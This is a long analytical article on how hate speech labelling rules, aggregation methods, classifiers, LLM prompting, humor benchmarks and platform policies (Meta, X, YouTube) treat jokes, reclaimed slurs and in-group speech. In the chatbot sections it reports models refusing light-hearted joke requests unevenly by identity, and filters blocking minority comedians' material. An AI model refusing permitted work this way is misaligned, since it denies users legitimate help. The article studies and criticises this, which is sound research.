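The software can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries using data from Kumar and colleagues' survey. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

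The software estimates each juror's vote on a new post from about 20 comments that juror rated earlier, so no juror reads the post itself. Its average error for an individual was 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, much better than a conventional model's 1.05, but an error of 0.62 can easily change a vote on a borderline joke. Whoever runs the model also chooses the jury, and could choose one that approves of nearly anything. That choice is at least explicit, whereas the result of a majority vote depends on who signed up to annotate.

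### A scale that allows for strict and lenient annotators

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus places comments on a scale instead of counting votes. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), 11,143 annotators answered its ten questions on a total of 50,070 comments. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) lists the questions' topics: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment is hate speech.

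A Rasch model, a type of statistical model often used for exams, turns the answers into one score per comment. Its formula is:

log(p<sub>nijk</sub> / p<sub>nij(k−1)</sub>) = θ<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that annotator j, answering question i about comment n, chooses answer k instead of the next milder answer. The right side has four parts:

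- θ<sub>n</sub> is the comment's hate score, which the researchers want to know.
- δ<sub>i</sub> is the question's difficulty. It is higher for genocide than for insult, because a comment must be more extreme before annotators say yes.
- α<sub>j</sub> is the annotator's severity.
- τ<sub>k</sub> is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k.

"Severity" is a confusing name because it suggests harshness toward the people who wrote the text. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that a severe annotator has a higher threshold for calling something hateful and so gives *fewer* hateful ratings.

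Suppose annotators answer yes or no to whether a comment dehumanises a group. The comment's score is 1.5, and the difficulty terms add up to 0.5. For an annotator with a severity of 0, the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 1, which means a 73% chance of "yes". For one with a severity of 2, they are −1, which means a 27% chance. Under the model, these two annotators will often give opposite answers about the same comment.

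Kennedy and colleagues don't require annotators to agree with each other, only to be individually consistent. To tell a lenient annotator from one who happened to get mild comments, the researchers gave each annotator six comments from a shared reference set and 20 others. At least four people read each comment.

The correction can fail on jokes and slurs because it gives each annotator one severity for all comments, while people can be strict about one kind of speech and lenient about another. In Sap and colleagues' survey, conservatives were less likely than liberals to see racism in anti-Black posts but more likely to see it in posts in African American English, and a single severity can't correct for both. Researchers can add terms to the model for such patterns, as Sachdeva and Boudol do for the identity of a comment's target, but only for patterns they already suspect.

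### Five annotators, two messages

A made-up example shows how much the method can matter. Five annotators label messages B and D as hateful or not. Two are gay and use wheelchairs, so they belong to the target group of both messages. They recognise the greeting in B as friendly and label it "not hateful", but they find the remark in D demeaning enough to label it "hateful". The other three label B "hateful" because of the slur and D "not hateful" because they see only kindness in it.

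| Method | Message B: reclaimed slur | Message D: kind but demeaning remark |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Hateful (3–2) | Not hateful (3–2) |
| Vote of group members only | Not hateful (2–0) | Hateful (2–0) |
| Soft label | 0.6 hateful | 0.4 hateful |
| Separate shares for group members and others | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Jury with eight of twelve seats for group members | Not hateful (8–4) | Hateful (8–4) |
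| Rasch score | Higher | Lower |

Counting only the group members' votes changes the label of message B to not hateful and that of message D to hateful. B is restored and D is removed, so the number of messages removed stays the same, though people sometimes assume that listening to target groups means removing more speech.

The soft label keeps the disagreement but can't reproduce the group's verdict. No threshold removes message D and keeps message B, because B has the higher share. A platform that removes everything above 0.5 gets the same result as the majority vote. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes both messages, and raising it to 0.7 keeps both.

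The Rasch model doesn't help either. Each of the five annotators answered "hateful" exactly once, so the model would estimate the same severity for all of them and make no correction. It would then rank message B as more hateful because more of them labeled it hateful.

Under jury learning, the result depends on how many seats group members have. If jurors vote like the five annotators, both verdicts reverse when group members have more than half of the seats, and both votes are tied when they have exactly half. Real annotation is messier than this example. If one of the two group members changed their mind about message B, the group's own vote on it would be tied.

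### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Annotators often disagree even when they have only a few labels to choose from. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three workers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) split the workers only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

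In 57.4% of disputed test posts, at least one worker chose "normal", so in most disputes the workers disagreed about whether anything was wrong with the post at all. Muhumuza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that disagreement concentrates on the line between hate and offence. Posts labelled "offensive" were the most disputed (67.9%, compared with 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts), but a middle category would tend to be, since annotators who disagree with it can choose either a milder or a more severe label.

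The disagreement could still come from carelessness. HateXplain's workers had also marked the words that justified their labels, so Muhumuza and colleagues checked whether workers who disagreed had noticed different things, and found that they mostly hadn't. When one worker chose "hate speech" and another "offensive", their marked words overlapped about as much as when both chose the same label (an average of 0.59 against 0.57, where 1 means identical). This suggests that they had read the same words but set different thresholds. The evidence is weaker when a post contains an obvious slur, because even a careless worker will mark it.

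The researchers then trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels, and a third to predict each of 106 workers' labels separately and average the predictions.

| Model | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about hate or offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate predictions | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

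When annotators split two to one on a post, accuracy counts the majority's label as the correct answer, so a model that had correctly learned the minority's view would lose points. This weakens Muhumuza and colleagues' conclusion that the low accuracy on disputed posts is a failure of all three methods. The last column is more useful because it shows that the model with separate predictions was much less confident when it got these posts wrong. A platform could therefore send that model's uncertain cases to a person.

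They recommend replacing the choice between hate and offence with a graded scale of harm, say from 1 to 5. Annotators might find that easier, but it won't make them agree exactly. Kumar and colleagues used a five-point scale, and all five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of comments. A platform that uses the scale to decide which posts to remove would also have to choose a cutoff.

### Whether to keep the disagreement

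Keeping every annotator's answer lets people change how they combine the answers and study disagreements, which they can't do with gold labels alone. If a dataset records who voted for what, a platform can start with a majority vote and later give the target group more weight without paying anyone to label the posts again. A researcher can also check whether the dissenters were careless or had something in common.

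The argument for a single label is that a rule has to produce one answer. A platform must decide whether to remove a post even if only 60% of annotators call it hateful, and a user who loses an account is entitled to know which rule they broke rather than how annotators voted. If annotators disagree because a prescriptive guideline has a gap, a soft label preserves the confusion, while a more detailed guideline might remove it, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

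The reply is right about enforcement, but a dataset maker can keep all the answers and still publish one label per post, as long as the method for choosing the label is public. Keeping details of annotators' race or sexuality creates a privacy risk, so the public version might need to show only broad groups or leave out small ones.

The method should also follow from the question in the guideline. If the question is how members of the target group would take a message, their answers should decide the label, and there should be enough of them to form a reasonable sample. If the question is what the speaker meant, group members' votes deserve extra weight only where they know the slang or custom better than others do. If the question is how the recipient felt, strangers' votes can't replace asking the recipient, however they are counted.

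## Effects on classifiers and language models

An annotation guideline affects a model trained on gold labels only through those labels. A rule can also reach a model directly, through a definition of hate speech in the prompt or through the training that teaches a chatbot which requests to refuse.

### Learning from labels

A classifier learns to rely on whatever in the text best predicts the label. If annotators saw neither the speaker nor the thread, and marked most posts containing a slur as hateful, the slur is the best predictor. Sap and colleagues' classifiers learned a bias against African American English from their training labels in much the same way. A classifier can't learn an exemption for in-group speakers from such labels, because the data doesn't identify the speakers.

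For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 3,728 short texts to find weaknesses of this kind. They sorted the texts into 29 tests and ran four models on them. The models were two versions of BERT (an early language model) trained to detect hate speech, Google's Perspective, and SiftNinja, a commercial filter from the company Two Hat. The table shows how often each model called a text hateful in four of the tests.

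| Kind of text | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group, no slur | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hateful use of a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Harmless swearing | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The four models classified only 18.5–39.5% of the 81 reclaimed slurs correctly, which is worse than random guessing. All four flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two tests may use a different mix of slurs, so this doesn't show that reclaiming a slur made the models more likely to flag it, but there is little sign that they could tell the two uses apart. This was clearest with SiftNinja, which missed more than nine in ten statements of open hatred but flagged four in five reclaimed slurs, much as a list of banned words would.

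The examples in HateCheck were also fairly easy. Five annotators checked every text, and Röttger and colleagues dropped the ones on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. Agreement was very high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93), whereas Chance and colleagues' annotators barely agreed about real posts with slurs. HateCheck also contains no jokes. Röttger and colleagues had interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate and found no consensus on when humour is hateful, which one interviewee called a value judgment. Passing every test in HateCheck therefore doesn't show how a model would classify message A, the joke about women drivers.

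Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) found in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* that Perspective rated the tweets of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The queens' scores were higher partly because they used mock insults of the kind that Díaz and colleagues defend. Perspective also measures rudeness, so a white nationalist can spread hatred politely and still score low.

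Jigsaw will keep Perspective in service until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and won't help users move to another one. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe Perspective as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically, including in tests of language models, and document how much researchers came to depend on it. After the closure, nobody will be able to run Perspective on new texts, so anyone who wants to show that a replacement treats reclaimed slurs better will have only old scores for comparison.

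### Putting the definition in the prompt

A language model can label posts without training on a labelled dataset. Given a definition of hate speech and a post, it outputs yes or no. Changing the definition takes a minute, whereas a classifier needs a new set of labels. But the model may apply a built-in definition of hate speech regardless of the prompt.

Bunovska's bachelor's thesis, *The Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations* (2026), tested this with six definitions: two from Bulgarian and Croatian law, two from the policies of Meta and Reddit, and two that Bunovska wrote using Khurana and colleagues' criteria. Bunovska relabelled 3,634 samples from an extended version of HateCheck for each definition, so the correct label for a text could change with the definition. Two small models then labelled every text with and without the definition. The table shows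 the share of non-hateful texts that they flagged as hateful.

| Definition | Flan-T5-XL, no definition | Flan-T5-XL, definition given | Qwen2.5-3B, no definition | Qwen2.5-3B, definition given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian law | 66% | 54% | 82% | 77% |
| Croatian law | 43% | 29% | 66% | 56% |
| Meta | 43% | 32% | 66% | 70% |
| Reddit | 54% | 39% | 74% | 68% |
| Criteria, inclusions only | 60% | 51% | 78% | 77% |
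| Criteria, inclusions and exclusions | 60% | 49% | 78% | 78% |

Adding a definition to the prompt mostly reduced wrong flags, but it changed only 5–10% of the models' labels and never raised the F1 score by as much as 0.05. The clearest example is the Bulgarian definition, which covers neither gender nor sexual orientation, so an attack on women or gay people isn't hateful under it. With that definition in the prompt, Qwen still flagged 77% of the texts it should have passed. Meta's policy made Qwen less accurate, as 62% of the labels it changed went from right to wrong. Bunovska suspects that the policy's length may be the reason.

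Both models have only about 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow a definition more closely. Mamaev and colleagues' results also suggest that the content of a definition has some effect.

Bunovska reads three of the six definitions (Meta's and the two based on the criteria) as exempting people who speak about their own group. This could have been a good test of message B, the gay man's greeting, but only 80 of the texts involved in-group speech, too few for a separate analysis. Reading ten examples closely, Bunovska noticed that Flan-T5 had trouble with reclaimed slurs in texts about women, and that supplying a definition didn't reliably help.

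### Ten questions instead of one

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, never ask the model whether a post is hate speech. They put ten narrower yes/no questions to it, each in a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence another. Most are about the content of the post, such as whether it targets a protected group, uses a slur or negative stereotype, dehumanises people or wishes them harm. The last two are closer to the dispute over intent and effect:

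- Question 9 is whether the speaker seems to mean the hateful message seriously, as opposed to quoting it, reporting it or joking.
- Question 10 is whether a member of the target group could reasonably feel attacked, threatened or demeaned because of their identity.

A decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes/no branches, turns the language model's ten answers into a label. Software builds the tree from a dataset's gold labels by finding the questions that best separate hateful posts from the rest, so the rule for combining the answers comes from the annotators.

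Girón and colleagues measure success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Compared with simply asking a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral whether a text was hate speech, using the checklist raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck. The comparison favours the checklist, because its prompts included explanations and worked examples that the simple prompt lacked, and its tree was already trained on labelled posts.

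Training the same model directly on labels is a stronger baseline. When both methods learned from HateXplain, direct training did better on HateXplain's own test posts (0.92 against 0.83), but its average on four other datasets fell to 0.66, while the checklist's was 0.90. When both learned from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, direct training was slightly ahead even on the other datasets (0.91 against 0.90). The checklist therefore seems to protect against peculiar labels in a training set, but not to help much when the training set is good.

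The trees relied heavily on question 9, about dehumanisation, and hardly at all on question 10, about harm. A post that dehumanises a group almost always demeans its members too, so once a tree has used the answer about dehumanisation, the answer about harm adds little, even if annotators care about harm. Girón and colleagues explain the low weight of the question about protected groups in the same way. But giving harm so little weight is a problem for message D, the kindly meant remark to a wheelchair user, which is objectionable only because of the harm and would get a "no" on most of the other questions.

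Question 9 is also implicitly a rule about jokes, because it groups joking with quoting and reporting. A model that recognises message A as a joke should answer "no". That answer generally counts in the speaker's favour, however demeaning the joke is, which is the opposite of what Fortuna and Nunes wanted.

Two of the published cases illustrate the effect of question 9. In one, the text is a line from a rap song that contains slurs and describes a killing, and its gold label was "hateful". The model treated the line as a quotation and answered "no" to question 9, and the tree then labelled it not hateful. That seems right for a lyric, but the tree's confidence was only 0.51, close to chance.

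The other case is a post that uses the n-word variant ending in -a and calls the people it refers to dirty. The model classified the statement as sincere, and the tree labelled the post hateful. The gold label was "not hateful", which Girón and colleagues call a clear misannotation. They give no evidence about who wrote the post. It comes from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, whose guideline allows for everyday in-group usage. If the author was a Black person complaining about acquaintances, the annotators may have applied their guideline correctly. The checklist cannot take this into account because none of its ten questions is about the speaker's group.

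### Victim, moderator and bystander

*SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read each passage in three roles. As the victim, it looks for anything that would make the group under attack feel unsafe, degraded or stereotyped. As the moderator, it enforces a platform's rules and allows ordinary swearing. As a "cultural bystander", it looks for irony, quotation, coded insults and reclaimed slang. The roles correspond roughly to judging by effect, by written policy and by meaning in context. An auditor step then chooses among the answers.

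The bystander's instructions let the model treat a reclaimed word as harmless only if the passage itself shows that the speaker is using it affectionately or in celebration. Complaints, commands and mockery don't qualify. Message B should pass if the greeting is warm enough. If the same man used the same slur in a text telling his friend to hurry up, the message would probably fail, even though their friendship was the same.

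Lyu and colleagues gave the model a harder task than yes-or-no classification. It had to identify the target, the words that attack it and whether those words are harmful. An answer counted as correct only if all three parts exactly matched the annotators' answers. The table gives the scores on English texts, out of 100.

| Model | Same general prompt, three times | Three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.6 | 18.7 |
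| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 3.1 | 13.9 |

The roles evidently add something that repetition doesn't, but it is less clear that any single role matters. When Lyu and colleagues removed the victim role from the Qwen version, its average over the English measures fell only from 37.5 to 37.0, and when they removed the bystander role, the Chinese average rose very slightly. These scores mostly measure whether the system finds the right words in a passage, so they are a poor guide to whether the bystander role interprets reclaimed slurs correctly. Lyu and colleagues warn that the system can still flag reclaimed terms too readily.

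One English example was a crude remark that some behaviour wasn't cute. The moderator and the bystander judged it harmless, but the victim judged it harmful, and the auditor sided with the victim. The final answer listed the target of the attack as a swear word for the behaviour, not a person or group.

The way the auditor groups answers may have contributed to the "harmful" result. It treats two answers as similar mainly if they pick out the same target and the same words, and gives agreement about harm a weight of only 5%. The bystander answered "harmless" but picked out the same swear word as the victim, so its answer may have counted as support for the "harmful" reading.

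Giving a model a role is also a weak substitute for asking the recipient. The victim prompt describes its character as "highly sensitive", which builds in the same expectation that Henry and colleagues found in human observers. That description does not fit the friends in message C, who trade ethnic insults and enjoy it.

### A benchmark that judges jokes by theme

Developers use benchmarks to decide whether a model handles harmful content well, and these benchmarks also depend on labelling rules. For *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026), seven annotators labelled 3,000 written jokes, about 6,000 memes and 1,200 videos as safe or harmful, and a majority vote decided each gold label. The material was in English and Arabic, apart from some videos that can be understood without language.

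The paper gives two versions of its rule for harmful jokes. In the main text, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme to demean or target a person. In the boxed guideline, a joke is harmful if it contains any sexual, violent, racial, disability-related, religious or historical theme that could cause discomfort. One published example is a pun about a student who takes Viagra before an exam because the professor said to study hard. The annotators marked it harmful although it demeans nobody, a label that fits only the boxed version.

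Neither wording accounts for who tells the joke. A wheelchair user's stand-up routine about wheelchairs could count as harmful under the boxed guideline. Message A demeans women, and the version in the main text would probably cover it, but it might count as safe under the boxed guideline because the list of themes there includes neither driving nor sexism.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the annotators most closely on the written jokes, with a macro-F1 of 90.2 in English and 83.1 in Arabic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.4 and 78.4, lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro (84.5 and 81.8). Sharshar and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro often classified harmful jokes as benign. They also counted refusals as answers of "harmful", and suggest that this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score.

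However, refusals can't explain the harmful jokes that Gemini 3 Pro missed, because refusing to judge a harmful joke counted as a correct answer. The model caught 65% of the English jokes with implicit harm, compared with 88% for GPT-5.2. If many of the jokes it missed resemble the Viagra pun, it may be applying a narrower definition of harm than the guideline does, and training it to score higher would teach it to label puns about sex as harmful.

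### What chatbots refuse to write

Chatbots learn what to refuse from examples and ratings of replies, so the instructions behind those examples work like an annotation guideline. Outsiders mostly have to infer the rule from the chatbot's behavior. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* by swapping the identities of the people involved in a joke. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4. Newer models have superseded all five, so the figures below may not hold for current chatbots.

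In the first experiment, the models had to write the jokes. Kim and colleagues prepared 80 requests for a joke by one kind of person about another. Half were openly hostile, with verbs such as "mock" and "attack", and half were for something light-hearted. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply fulfilled the request. The table gives each model's refusal rate in the direction shown minus its rate in the opposite direction, in percentage points. These pairs had the largest gaps in their categories.

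| Joke requested | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor one | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person about a physically disabled one | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person about a Black one | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight person about a gay one | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
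| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

Claude refused 54 more of the 80 requests when the wealthy person was the one joking, which is the 67.5-point gap. The swap changes both who tells the joke and whom it is about, and Claude refuses before any joke is written, so the gap does not show a double standard about one joke.

To separate the effect of the speaker from that of the joke's target, Kim and colleagues also made the requests without naming a speaker. Among the speakers they single out, the largest increase in refusals was 20 points, when Claude was told that a joke about bisexual people came from a straight person. Naming a blind speaker lowered refusals by about 16 points. These effects are substantial but much smaller than the biggest gaps in the table, which suggests that the models were reacting at least as much to the target as to the speaker.

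How GPT-4o refused also depended on who was joking about whom. It flatly refused in 62.7% of cases when a White person was to joke about a Black person. When the roles were reversed, it did so in 25.0% of cases and often offered a milder joke instead.

### Judging a joke that stays the same

The second experiment did hold the joke fixed, changing only the identities of the speaker and listener. Kim and colleagues took 400 jokes that mention no social group and 737 that disparage one. They put each joke into a sentence in which one person tells it to another, then had the models classify the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain. For the disparaging jokes, neither person belonged to the group the joke was about.

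The models classified the intent of a joke about Chinese people as malicious 73.1% of the time when a White speaker told it to a Black listener, and 44.3% of the time when a Black speaker told it to a White listener. The gap was smaller on average for jokes that mention no group, but sometimes still large. The models classified an able-bodied speaker's joke to a disabled listener as malicious in 46.2% of cases, and a disabled speaker's joke to an able-bodied listener in 21.4%. Their classifications also reflected a stereotype of poor and fat speakers, whose jokes they labeled as self-mockery more often than the same jokes from other speakers.

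Grok's refusals depended little on identity for most pairs. But for jokes about a third group, its judgments of intent differed more between White and Black speakers than the other four models' did. A chatbot that refuses very little can evidently still judge people by their identity. Kim and colleagues used a different version of Grok for the intent judgments, so the comparison isn't exact.

In the third experiment, the models played the listener and replied to a joke. GPT-4o then scored how warmly the listener took it, from 1 (rejection) to 5 (a fully positive reaction). The figures below are averages over the five models, calculated from the published scores. They cover people described by a single trait (sex, race or wealth). "Privileged" means male, white or rich, and the listener is from the opposite group.

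| Relationship | Privileged speaker | Marginalised speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| None given | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Boss to subordinate | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Subordinate to boss | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Jokes between friends were rated most favorably, as they were by the human raters in O'Dea and colleagues' studies of slurs. Friendship improved the ratings of both kinds of speaker, but the gap between them was about as wide as in the other settings. These averages therefore don't support Kim and colleagues' further conclusion that friendship weakens the effect of privilege. When the descriptions covered ten traits instead of one, the gap grew to between 1.0 and 1.3 points, and it was again about as wide among friends as in the other settings.

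A second score, for how strongly the simulated listener objected to the joke, differed by as much as 2.2 points for Grok. The abstract reports a maximum of 1.5 and calls the score social harm, which overstates what it measures, since it is one model's rating of how another model played the listener.

The two workplace rows illustrate the difference. Subordinates' jokes were received worse than bosses' jokes, although a boss is in a better position to hurt someone. The models' results probably reflect office manners, since a subordinate laughs along with a boss's joke but a boss is free to look unamused. An annotator who judged by the listener's reaction would likewise misjudge message C if one of the friends were only playing along.

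### Which differences a rule could justify

Kim and colleagues accept that the same remark can mean different things from different people, so they don't want models to treat every speaker alike. But they want a model to apply one standard when it writes jokes, refusing a malicious joke by a gay person about straight people as well as the reverse. They want it to answer "uncertain" when it is judging a joke and has little evidence.

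Whether the refusal gaps are unfair depends on the guideline. The Dynamic codebook treats attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals as out of scope, so a model that followed it might well refuse a man's hostile joke about women and write a woman's hostile joke about men. HateCheck's definition covers sex, race and sexual orientation without exempting dominant groups, so a model that followed it should refuse both jokes if they amount to abuse. But that definition's list of protected characteristics includes neither wealth nor occupation, so it doesn't justify the largest gap in the table or the one about janitors. Probably no sensible guideline would call for refusing the light-hearted half of the requests in either direction.

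Leniency toward friends is easier to defend, because friendship is evidence of what a speaker means. But friendship should count only as weak evidence, since Radfar and colleagues found many toxic replies between mutual followers.

The result for jokes about Chinese people, where the models made a large allowance for Black speakers, is the hardest to justify. An exemption for in-group speakers can't explain it because neither person is Chinese. It also doesn't match how people seem to judge. In Thai and colleagues' experiment, merely belonging to another minority did not seem to earn a joker the same allowance as belonging to the group being joked about.

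Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford found that jokes about one group can make prejudice against similar groups more acceptable, so a Black listener may have more reason than a White one to dislike a joke about Chinese people. That could justify a higher rating for harm. But the models were rating intent, and the listener's worries don't reveal what the speaker meant. Perhaps the models based their ratings on the likely harm, as Swim and colleagues' participants did when intent was unclear.

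The prompts may have encouraged them. People don't normally mention that a White person is talking to a Black person, so a reader who is told this will assume it matters. Kim and colleagues report no human answers to the same question, so it is unclear how much this information would sway people too. But the models hardly ever chose "uncertain", although it was an option and would often be the sensible answer to a one-line joke from a stranger.

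Comedians have complained about a different result of this caution. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues interviewed twenty professional comedians who used AI in their work. Participants said the chatbots' safety filters erased minority groups and their perspectives, and called this a form of censorship. A filter that reacts to the group a joke mentions will block a gay comedian's material about gay life as readily as a stranger's mockery of it. Twenty interviews are too few to show how often this happens, and the comedians were using the chatbots of 2023.

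## Platform rules and how they are enforced

A platform's hate speech rule is a prescriptive guideline for live posts. Moderators and software compare each post with the rule, and their label determines whether the post stays up. They can know more than an annotator who has only the text, because the platform has the thread, the speaker's history and a record of who follows whom. A platform can also ask the recipient for their view, which dataset makers can rarely do.

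### What the rules allow

The table compares Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy (for Facebook, Instagram and Threads), YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, and the hateful conduct policy in X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025). Meta's entry on recipients' reports comes from its separate *Bullying and harassment* policy.

| Question | Meta | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does intent matter? | Mainly for exceptions, where it has to be clear | Yes, for slurs and for references to atrocities | Yes for incitement, but some content is banned whatever its purpose |
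| Are jokes or satire exempt? | Only satire that mocks the hateful element | No exemption | Satire of hate speech may be allowed |
| Are reclaimed slurs allowed? | Yes, if self-referential or empowering | Yes, if consensual | No specific exemption |
| Does the recipient's own report count? | Sometimes required for bullying | Sometimes needed | No special role |

Meta's definition of an attack doesn't mention intent. Intent matters when a speaker needs an exception, and Meta may remove the post if the intent is unclear, so the speaker bears the risk of being misunderstood. X's rule on slurs covers content that "intends to degrade or reinforce negative or harmful stereotypes". Like the Gab guideline, it doesn't make clear whether a moderator should look for the intent in the words or in the person who posted them.

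None of the three policies exempts jokes in general. Meta's satire exception applies only if the speaker is mocking or criticising the hateful idea, or whoever holds it. Message A, the joke about women drivers, repeats a stereotype without mocking it, so the exception wouldn't cover it. But the joke may not break Meta's rules in the first place. Meta's list of banned insults includes allegations of stupidity but doesn't mention bad driving, and its "harmful stereotypes" are dehumanising comparisons such as blackface. YouTube bans claims that a group is "less capable", so on a literal reading its rule is stricter about message A.

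YouTube also requires that the context excusing hateful material appear in the video's images or audio, not just in the title or description. This makes moderation easier, but a comedian whose regular viewers know the act may still have to explain it to everyone else.

Message B, the gay man's greeting, fits X's rule almost exactly. X recognises that members of a protected category may call each other by words that are usually slurs, and that consensual use can reclaim them. Meta's wording fits less well because the man isn't referring to himself, so a moderator would have to call the greeting "empowering", which is too strong a word for a simple hello. YouTube has no clause on reclaimed slurs, but it bans slurs that "incite or promote hatred", which a friendly greeting doesn't do.

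Meta's hate policy has no exemption for friends who trade ethnic insults, as in message C. X's hate policy covers direct messages as well as posts, and its clause on reclaimed slurs is about members of the same group. But X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) accepts that friends may consensually use terms that look abusive to outsiders. X therefore distinguishes the two senses of "in-group", members of the same group and friends, more clearly than most research guidelines do, though it doesn't say whether the allowance for friends also applies to slurs under the hate policy.

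YouTube came close to a rule for message C in a 2020 post, *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*. It said a comedy "roast" with slurs may be allowed if the person being insulted is visibly a willing participant. Viewers of a filmed performance can see the person laughing, but a text chat has no equivalent visual evidence.

Message D, the kindly meant remark to a wheelchair user, would probably stay up on all three platforms because it doesn't fit any of their definitions of an attack.

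TikTok's short summary of its rule, in a copy kept by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, bans content that promotes hate or attacks people for attributes such as race, religion or gender. A moderator could not answer any of the four questions in the table from this summary alone. TikTok scheduled a new version of its guidelines for September 24, 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026).

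### When the recipient's report counts

X says it "sometimes" needs to hear from the person a post targets before it acts, because moderators may be unable to tell abuse from a consensual conversation. X's *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy* gives friendly banter as an example and says X requires a report from the target or an authorised representative in certain scenarios. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023), a history of platforms' hate rules, quotes a 2017 version of Twitter's policy that already referred to "non-consensual" slurs.

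This is the closest any of these rules comes to judging a message by its effect on the recipient. It also avoids the profiling problem that Tedeschini and Fasulo encountered, since X promises never to ask people to prove or disprove that they belong to a protected group, and never to investigate whether they do. A moderator who hears from the recipient of message B doesn't need to know whether either man is gay.

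But X doesn't list the scenarios in which it requires such a report, so users can't tell when a bystander's complaint will be enough. A joke about women in general has no single recipient whose report could decide the case. When there is a recipient, the lack of a report is weak evidence that they consented. Kim and colleagues cited research in which victims rarely reported bullying, and someone playing along with a friend's insults has an obvious reason not to report the friend.

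Meta requires self-reporting in certain bullying cases to establish that the target feels bullied. Its hate policy has no such requirement. This is defensible because hate speech can harm people who aren't in the conversation, but it leaves moderators with less information for judging insults between friends.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta rewrote its "hate speech" policy in January 2025 and renamed it "hateful conduct". The change log shows the old and new wording together.

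Meta's current policy keeps the exceptions for satire and reclaimed slurs. The December 2024 text required people to "clearly indicate their intent", whereas the current one allows reclaimed slurs "where the speaker's intention is clear". The new wording seems slightly more generous, since an intention can be clear from the situation even if the speaker hasn't indicated it. But Meta still warns that it may remove posts whose intention is unclear.

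Several deletions matter more for the test messages. Meta removed the entry banning statements that one group is better or worse than another, which gave the example "I believe that males are superior to females". That entry could have covered a joke that women drive worse than men. Meta also dropped a sentence explaining that slurs create an atmosphere of exclusion even when the person they are aimed at doesn't belong to the group they name. The old definition plainly covered two straight friends who traded an anti-gay slur, but moderators now have to work out whether the current one does.

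Meta changed its rules to allow users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. It justifies this by citing political and religious debate and the "common non-serious usage" of words such as "weird". The permission applies even when the speaker is serious.

Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* notes that Meta deleted the statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", and reports that Meta also removed every mention of offline violence. The second claim isn't true of the current policy, which still links harmful stereotypes to offline violence. The policy's definition of slurs also still refers to "exclusion and intimidation", so the policy still mentions the effects of speech. The Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* reported that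 the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions, later called on the company to assess how the changes affect human rights.

### One statement, 29 rules

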